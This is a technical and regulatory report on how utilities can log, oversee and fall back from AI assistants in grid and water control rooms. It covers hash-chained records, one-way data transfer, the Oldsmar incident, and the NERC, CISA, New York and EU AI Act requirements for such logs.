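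Whoever runs the assistant shouldn't also control its log, because they might be the person under investigation. The system should record every time the log is read or changed.

The log also monitors the staff, because it records how long each operator spent on a proposal, what they typed and which advice they rejected. If a manager ranked operators by speed, the 75 seconds spent on the L2 proposal would look slow, even though the operator was also dealing with two alarms. Operators who expect such rankings may approve sooner or choose whichever reason for rejection looks safest, which would make the log less accurate.

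The log should still let the utility identify people, since it exists partly to establish who authorised an action. The utility could use code names in routine reviews and reveal a person's identity only for an incident investigation. It should agree these rules with staff before the assistant goes into service, and data-protection or employment law may require more.

### Redacting without breaking the chain

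Deleting a name from a chained entry changes its hash, so the redacted copy would look like a forgery. The utility can avoid this by hashing each field separately and building the chain from those hashes:

field hash = H(salt, text)

The salt is a long random number, different for each field. Without it, someone with the hash of an operator's name could hash the names of all 12 operators and see which matched. To redact a field, staff withhold its text and salt but leave its hash. The recipient can still recalculate the rest of the chain and confirm that the visible fields are unchanged, but can't tell whether the utility had a good reason to withhold the others.

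This also helps with write-once storage, because the utility can put only the hashes there and keep the text and salts in a separate, well-protected store. It can then delete personal details from that store when the law requires. The chain will still verify, although nobody can recover the deleted words.

### Getting the log out of the OT network

Reviewers usually work on the business network, but a connection that carries logs to them from the OT network could also let an attack in. CISA recommends one-way transfer for data leaving OT, with audited staging areas to hold the data in transit. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back.

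The receiver can't acknowledge an entry or ask for a lost one to be resent, so the sender should transmit each entry more than once and keep its own copy. If a number is still missing outside, staff have to request that entry another way, such as by phoning someone on the OT side. The newest hash can travel over the same link, which gives the utility its outside copy of the hash.

An assistant in execution mode must stop if the log server hasn't confirmed its last entry. A server outside OT can't send that confirmation back over a one-way link, so there has to be a log server inside OT as well.

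### When logging fails

In execution mode, a missing log triggers fallback. The gateway can enforce this by writing each command to the log and sending it only after the write is confirmed. The operator takes over without the assistant's help at first, because staff need to check SCADA to establish what the assistant had already done.

If logging fails when a task is already in advisory mode, it is less clear whether the model should stop. The operator makes each decision, and the SCADA log and voice recordings still show what the operator did. Log servers may well fail during an emergency, when good advice could be most useful. But bad advice can cause a bad decision, and without the model's log nobody could later trace the decision to the advice.

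A logging failure can also be a sign of wider trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that after FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed, two servers went down, and screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took as long as 59 seconds. An assistant fed by the same computers might have given advice based on old data.

A local copy resolves most of this conflict. At 100 MB a day, the assistant's own computers could easily store weeks of sessions until the log server was back online.

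| What has failed | Execution mode | Advisory mode |
|---|---|---|
| Log server only | Send no new commands | Continue for up to 30 minutes on the local copy, with a warning on the screen |
| Log server and local copy | Send no new commands | Stop, unless the shift supervisor allows advice for a stated reason and someone records the screen |

The 30-minute limit is an example, and a utility might choose a different one. Whatever it chooses, the alarm has to reach the operators. FirstEnergy's computers automatically paged its support staff about the server failures, but the staff didn't tell the control room.

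Repairs may also have to wait. FirstEnergy's staff and operators discussed a full restart that afternoon but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have temporarily left them with even fewer functions. Once logging resumes, the log should record when the gap began and ended. Entries from the local copy should keep their original times and be labeled as having arrived late.

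### Oldsmar: an intrusion or a typing error?

On 5 February 2021, someone at or connected to the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it, and the water supply was unaffected. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called the event an unlawful intrusion in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021).

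Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which relied on public information, also treated it as an attack. According to the report, the operator noticed the cursor move at 8:00 but wasn't concerned, because supervisors often connected remotely. At 13:30 it moved again and changed the setting. The laboratory thought the attacker had very likely exploited weaknesses such as shared usernames and passwords. The attacker supposedly got in through the remote-access program TeamViewer, but CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that nobody ever confirmed this.

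Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported a different account from Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, who called the event a "non-event" caused by user error. He said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee who reported the change had probably caused it. But in remarks quoted by WTSP, a Florida television station, he said only that by the end of the investigation the employee "was assumed to have caused it", which is weaker than a finding from the plant's records.

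The FBI claimed less than Braithwaite did. It said it was "not able to confirm that this incident was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion", which leaves open both an intrusion that left too little evidence and an ordinary mistake. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) goes further in its headline than the FBI did. It also reports that the FBI's spokesperson didn't address why the bureau hadn't published its findings, and that the sheriff's investigation was still open.

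Water-ISAC, a water-industry security group, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the zeros already in the box. Replacing the 1 in "100" with 111 would give 11,100, and replacing it with 110 would give 11,000. CyberScoop reports 11,000 and the other accounts report 11,100, so we can't tell from the published figures which mistake would fit. A typing error is plausible but not proven.

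By then the claim that Oldsmar was attacked had influenced policy debates. According to CyberScoop, the head of CISA cited the incident in a budget hearing in 2022, and a US Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned it when announcing new rules for water utilities in March 2023.

The investigators haven't published the plant's logs, so outsiders can't tell whether missing records caused the dispute. A record of the remote connections and the console that sent the command could help distinguish the two explanations. But if staff did share passwords, the account name alone wouldn't identify the person, and a hash chain would have proved only that nobody changed that name afterwards.

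## What regulators and standards require

No federal rule required the Oldsmar plant to log each command and the person who sent it. Similarly, as of December 2026, no NERC standard or article of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires a control room that uses a language model to log the full prompt, the retrieved documents or the operator's approval. Some binding rules cover parts of the record, but the most specific advice is in voluntary guidance.

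A NERC reliability standard becomes law in the United States once FERC approves it, and a utility that violates one can be fined more than $1 million a day. Nobody can fine a utility for departing from guidance, although a regulator may ask after an accident why it did so. Drafts have even less force, because their wording can still change.

### The CISA-led principles

The guidance closest to the subject is a set of principles on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners in five other countries. NSA (2025) announced the release on 3 December 2025. All of the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

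CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to list every AI component in their OT, and anything that depends on it, and to log the inputs and outputs. Their example of an audit trail, for a predictive maintenance system, also includes timestamps. For a language model, "inputs" should mean the whole prompt, but the agencies don't specify this, so a utility that saved only the operator's typed question could argue it had followed the advice.

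The guidance is clearer about how to identify the AI. The log should give it an identifier distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so that staff can trace its decisions for compliance and forensic work.

The advice on human control depends on what the AI system does. If it only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the utility's existing process for approving changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI updates control logic, they recommend building in points where a person intervenes, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change of state. On line L2, for example, the assistant might have to stop and wait for the operator if the meters at the two ends disagreed or another line tripped.

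Utilities should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. The document gives no values for these thresholds. It also says utilities should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their safety and incident-response procedures.

The strongest statement in the guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not" make OT safety decisions, because they can invent facts. It appears in a table of risks and does not amount to a ban on execution mode. Elsewhere, the agencies advise utilities to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, and NSA, in its summary, asks for a human in "critical decisions". Under that wording, an assistant might be allowed to lower a pump's speed slightly at night, but not to decide whether a line is safe to energise.

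A utility can make some of this advice binding through its contracts. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest requiring the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to specify when the utility can switch AI features off. The utility could also require the vendor to supply the fields of the session record, such as the exact model version. It would then have a legal claim if the vendor stopped supplying the version, even though no regulator requires that field.

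### NIST's unfinished profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose "profiles" adapt it to particular uses. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile for critical infrastructure that would cover operational technology (OT) and industrial control systems. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy and water among the sectors the profile will address and reports that NIST has invited people from those sectors to help shape it.

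The profile was still at the concept stage in mid-2026, so it offered no logging practices that utilities could adopt. The underlying framework may also change, because NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as under revision. Utilities that want the profile to cover records of prompts or approvals can ask for that now.

### NERC standards that already apply

NERC's standards cover people, computers and communications in general, and five of them affect an assistant on the high-voltage network. *Standards Update* (Coyne, August 2026), prepared for Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, lists the standards with future enforcement dates. The list includes successors to the three cybersecurity standards, but none to the two standards on operating instructions and certified operators.

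| Standard | Current version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Operating instructions | COM-002-4 | None scheduled |
| Certified operators | PER-003-2 | None scheduled |
| Security event logs | CIP-007-6 | CIP-007-7.1, from 1 July 2028 |
| Change control | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5, from 1 July 2028 |
| Protected information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4.1, from 1 July 2028 |

COM-002 governs how operators give instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of equipment on the bulk network, and excludes discussion of possible options. The assistant's proposal to lower G7 by 40 MW is therefore not an operating instruction, but the operator's telephone call ordering the plant to make the reduction is. The person at the plant must then repeat the order, and the operator must confirm the repetition is correct or give the order again.

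That exchange protects against a misheard number, but both people could correctly repeat a wrong figure of 60 MW that the assistant had calculated from an old snapshot. The definition also fits execution mode badly, because when software sends the setting without a human decision, no operating personnel have issued a command. The standard doesn't identify anyone as the issuer in that case.

PER-003 requires utilities to staff real-time positions that perform reliability-related tasks with NERC-certified operators, so a utility can't leave such a position to an assistant. But the rule applies to the position rather than to each command, and conventional programs have long adjusted generators under certified operators' supervision. An assistant in execution mode could work under the same arrangement. The standard doesn't specify how closely the certified operator has to watch, or how many automated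 tasks one operator can supervise.

The three CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection) standards deal with cybersecurity. Whether they apply to an assistant depends partly on whether the failure or misuse of its computer would harm the reliable operation of the bulk network within 15 minutes. An assistant that can send a setting to a large generator could well meet this test. A utility might conclude that an advisory assistant does not, because an operator still has to act on its answer. Even then, many of the same requirements apply if the assistant runs inside the protected network of a system that does meet the test.

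To help detect and investigate cyberattacks, CIP-007 requires logs of successful logins, failed attempts to log in or gain access, and malicious software, as far as the equipment can record them. In the overloaded line example, such a log could show that Assistant 1 signed in to the gateway at 14:00, but not that it proposed 40 MW at 14:06. The standard also requires an alert when this logging fails, which addresses one of the problems at FirstEnergy in 2003. It doesn't require an alert when the record of prompts is missing.

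Under the current CIP-010, a utility keeps a baseline for each covered system, listing its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and update the baseline within 30 days. Replacing the program that runs a model would clearly count as such a change. It is much less clear whether a new system instruction or document index counts, because these are text and data rather than software. Yet an edit to the system instructions could affect the assistant's proposals more than a security patch would. A hosted model is even harder to control this way, because the provider can change it without touching the utility's own computers.

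CIP-011 requires utilities to identify and protect information that someone could use to attack their control systems. Server names and network addresses in the session record would normally qualify. The fact that L2 overloads when its parallel line trips would be just as useful to an attacker, but it may not qualify because it describes the power network rather than the computers. Mejia's *Grid Transformation* identifies CIP-011 and an access requirement in CIP-004 as the rules for protected information held in the cloud. If prompts to a hosted model contain protected information, the utility has to control who can read them at the provider as well as on its own premises.

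These standards cover the bulk electric system, which mostly means equipment at 100 kV and above. They don't cover water systems or most local distribution networks, including many of the feeders on which restoration software works. In October 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency withdrew that year's cybersecurity requirements for water utilities after states and water associations challenged them in court. A 2018 federal law still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic systems, but it doesn't require them to keep audit logs.

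### What NERC and FERC did in 2026

The main legal change in 2026 was Order No. 919, in which FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards. The revisions are meant to let utilities use new technology, including virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The order affects the computers that language models run on, though it isn't about the models themselves.

The revised standards allow utilities to control changes without a fixed baseline, because virtual systems change often and can move between servers. This flexibility could suit an assistant better than a baseline that lists installed programs. The utility chooses the method, so it could, for example, treat the model, the instructions and the index as one tested combination and require approval for a change to any of them.

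The order took effect on 26 May 2026. The standards become enforceable on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later. Utilities can adopt them earlier by notifying their regional body.

FERC was less comfortable with a new exception for equipment that can't do what a standard requires. Under the present rules, a utility applies for permission to use another safeguard. NERC proposed letting utilities decide this themselves, "per system capability", as long as they document the limitation and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC was concerned that neither it nor NERC could oversee such decisions, so it ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, compulsory reporting and an annual summary. If a vendor's assistant software can't produce a required security log, the utility may be able to use the exception, but it will have to report doing so.

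NERC has also begun to consider AI directly. In January 2026 it released a roadmap for its CIP standards. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis) says it evaluates the current standards against evolving risks, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI and cloud services among those risks. The roadmap makes recommendations but imposes no duties, and NERC's 2024 white paper on AI isn't binding either.

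NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, lists AI tools as one of the main subjects of NERC's work over the next three years. But none of the nine projects that NERC expects to finish before changing its drafting process is about these tools. The new process should be fully in place in the third or fourth quarter of 2027. The enforcement date for the revised CIP standards is almost four years after NERC filed them in July 2024. If NERC filed an AI standard at the end of 2027 and it took as long, utilities would not have to comply until late 2031.

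FERC can speed up the development of standards by setting a deadline. In July 2026 it ordered NERC to submit standards on "computational loads" by the end of the year, according to Coyne. Those standards are about the risks that large computing facilities pose to the grid as users of electricity. They don't regulate AI that helps run the grid.

Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a more relevant draft, a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards that would run in parallel with the existing ones and be more flexible for cloud and other outside providers. An informal comment period ended on 21 August 2026, and NERC expected drafting to finish by December. The existing standards apply for now, but if FERC eventually approves the new series, it could settle how a utility may use a hosted model for protected work.

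### The New York audit and other state inquiries

State regulators can ask about systems that NERC's standards don't cover. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that each utility had 60 days, until 16 November, to file an inventory of every use. They must also disclose their policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. After the first report, they must file twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

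The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it covers an assistant in advisory mode. The commission's concerns include invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and growing dependence on AI for basic tasks.

Utilities must comply with the order, but as reported it requires disclosure rather than a particular kind of log. A utility could meet the filing duty by listing its assistant and submitting a weak logging policy. The commission could then find the policy inadequate, and it plans to use the reports to decide what regulation is needed. The reports may make New York the first state to learn how many utilities can reconstruct what an assistant did.

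The Connecticut petition of October 2026 requests a similar inquiry, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The inquiry would cover the details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern the system's use, and outside vendors. The petition creates no duty for utilities unless the regulator acts on it.

Arizona began earlier and put more emphasis on the benefits. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry into Potential Use* (2026) announced a docket on using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The docket, opened on 24 March, covers daily plant operations and distribution systems. Opening it started a discussion but did not set a logging rule.

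### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law and comes closer than any American rule to requiring an AI audit log. Most of its logging and oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties are split between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that buys an assistant is normally the deployer, but one that builds an assistant around a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name can be both.

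Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and check how it operates in use. The article doesn't specify which events to record in a control room. Developers could reasonably log a refused tool call as relevant to risk, but they might leave out passages that the system retrieved and then rejected.

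For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the same article lists the minimum log contents: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These items have close equivalents in a control room, namely the session time, the document index, the prompt and the approver, but lawmakers chose not to extend the list to critical infrastructure.

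Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias as a danger. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a model may carry out actions itself if oversight is effective. Reversing an output doesn't undo the physical effects it has already had.

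Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. That could be a good time to agree on who may read the operators' session records.

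### Whether an advisory assistant is a "safety component"

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A control-room assistant is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

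The EU AI Act's general definition of "safety component" includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles, describes the term more narrowly for critical infrastructure. It refers to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. It excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity.

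An assistant that only advises can still be a safety component, even if it cannot operate any equipment. The recital's examples include a system for monitoring water pressure, and such a system may only warn someone.

The best argument for the opposing view rests on the word "directly". In the overloaded-line example, the assistant contributes to safety only indirectly, because an operator considers its advice and protective relays can disconnect the line if the operator fails to act. That argument is weaker if the utility relies on the assistant to notice the overload.

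The condition that infrastructure can function without the component could exclude an assistant that a utility depends on to balance supply and demand. Someone could argue that the network needs the assistant to function, so it is not a safety component. The rule might then cover a simple pressure alarm but not the most influential system in the control room. A court might instead rely on the general definition, which has no such condition and includes any component whose failure endangers people.

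| Use of the assistant | Is it likely to be a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Summarising next-day outage requests | Probably not, if staff check safety separately |
| Searching the library of procedures | Probably not, unless operators rely on it for safety limits |
| Warning that chlorine in drinking water is dangerously high | Probably, even though it only advises |
| Proposing how to relieve an overloaded line | Unclear; it depends on the intended purpose and the other safeguards |
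| Relieving an overloaded line in execution mode | More likely, but the wording of recital 55 leaves room for dispute |

These are interpretations, not rulings. The intended purpose matters a good deal, and it depends on what the provider writes in the instructions and sales material, so a provider may state that its assistant is "not for safety decisions". If a utility then changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the utility can take on the provider's duties.

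Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. A system that translates alarm messages might qualify, but one that proposes setting G7 to 270 MW is less likely to, because its purpose is to influence the decision. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market or into service.

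A utility that is unsure whether its assistant counts as high-risk would do better to build the log as if it did. This takes little work compared with adding records later, and an investigator will need the records either way.

### How the dates changed

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They agreed on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

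On that timetable, a control-room assistant doesn't yet have to meet Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exception may not apply to an assistant for long, because utilities and vendors replace models often, and a new model with new tools could count as a significant design change. A utility should check the final wording of the amendments in the consolidated Act before relying on the exception or on either date.

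### Two standards on AI logging

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, with a model of the information to record. ISO and IEC put a draft to a vote in 2025. A utility that cites the standard in a contract should name the edition, because requirements can change between a draft and the published text.

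prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, as the "prEN" in its name indicates. European standards bodies are writing it to support the AI Act. Once such a standard is final and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft gives no such protection. An international standard doesn't give it either, unless Europe adopts the text and the Commission lists it.

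Both documents cover AI systems in general, from recruitment software to medical tools, so even their final versions are unlikely to address the link between a tool call and a SCADA command, or the quality flag on a meter reading. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise describe current international AI standards as broadly aimed at IT rather than OT. The agencies point to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, but these cover protection against attack, not the full record of an operator's decision.

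### How long utilities must keep records

The legal minimums vary widely, and none was set with an assistant's session record in mind.

| Record | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings of operating instructions | 90 days | COM-002-4 |
| Security event logs at the control centres covered | 90 consecutive days | CIP-007-6 |
| Evidence that the utility complied with a CIP standard | Three calendar years | CIP standards |
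| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system | Six months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system | Ten years after release | AI Act, Article 18 |

Under the cybersecurity rules, a utility may delete a login record after 90 days, but for three years it has to be able to prove that it was keeping such records properly. Enforcement bodies can also ask it to keep particular evidence for longer.

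In the EU, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the vendor and the utility each hold part of a hosted assistant's logs, their contract should give investigators access to both parts.

Six months, let alone 90 days, is too short to keep session records for a major investigation. The final report on the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 came out in 2026, but a record from that day deleted after six months would have been gone by the end of October 2025. A utility should suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs, and keep routine session records long enough for slow problems, such as a badly calibrated forecast, to become visible. It also needs a reason for keeping personal data, because EU law doesn't allow an organisation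 to hold such data indefinitely just in case.

### Requirements compared with the record an investigator needs

The next table lists, for each part of the record, the closest binding rules and the CISA-led guidance. The AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems, and only from the dates above. The last column lists what neither the rules nor the guidance specifies, which a utility has to write into its own procedures and vendor contracts.

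| Part of the record | Closest binding rule | CISA-led guidance | Specified in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | AI Act, Article 12: automatic records of events relevant to risk | Log inputs and outputs | Full prompt text, system instructions, exact model version and sampling settings |
| Sources | NERC's TOP-010: criteria for the quality of real-time data, but not for prompts | Log inputs | Document revision and effective dates, passages left out, and the time and quality flag of each measurement in the prompt |
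| Tool calls | CIP-007: logins and failed access attempts | Separate AI identity and access logs | Proposed and validated inputs, refusals, retries, and the link to the SCADA command |
| Approvals | PER-003: certified operators. COM-002: repetition of spoken instructions. AI Act, Article 14: effective oversight | Points where a person intervenes | Copy of the screen, time open, edits, reasons for rejection, and an approval tied to one exact action |
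| Uncertainty | AI Act, Article 15: accuracy stated in the instructions for use | Know the expected rates of false alarms and missed events | Uncertainty of each answer, the method behind it, and later checks against results |
| Rollback | CIP-009: recovery plans for computer systems. AI Act, Article 14: ability to override, reverse and stop | Known good state, and thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Plan for reversing each physical action, values of the thresholds, and who may restore the model's authority |
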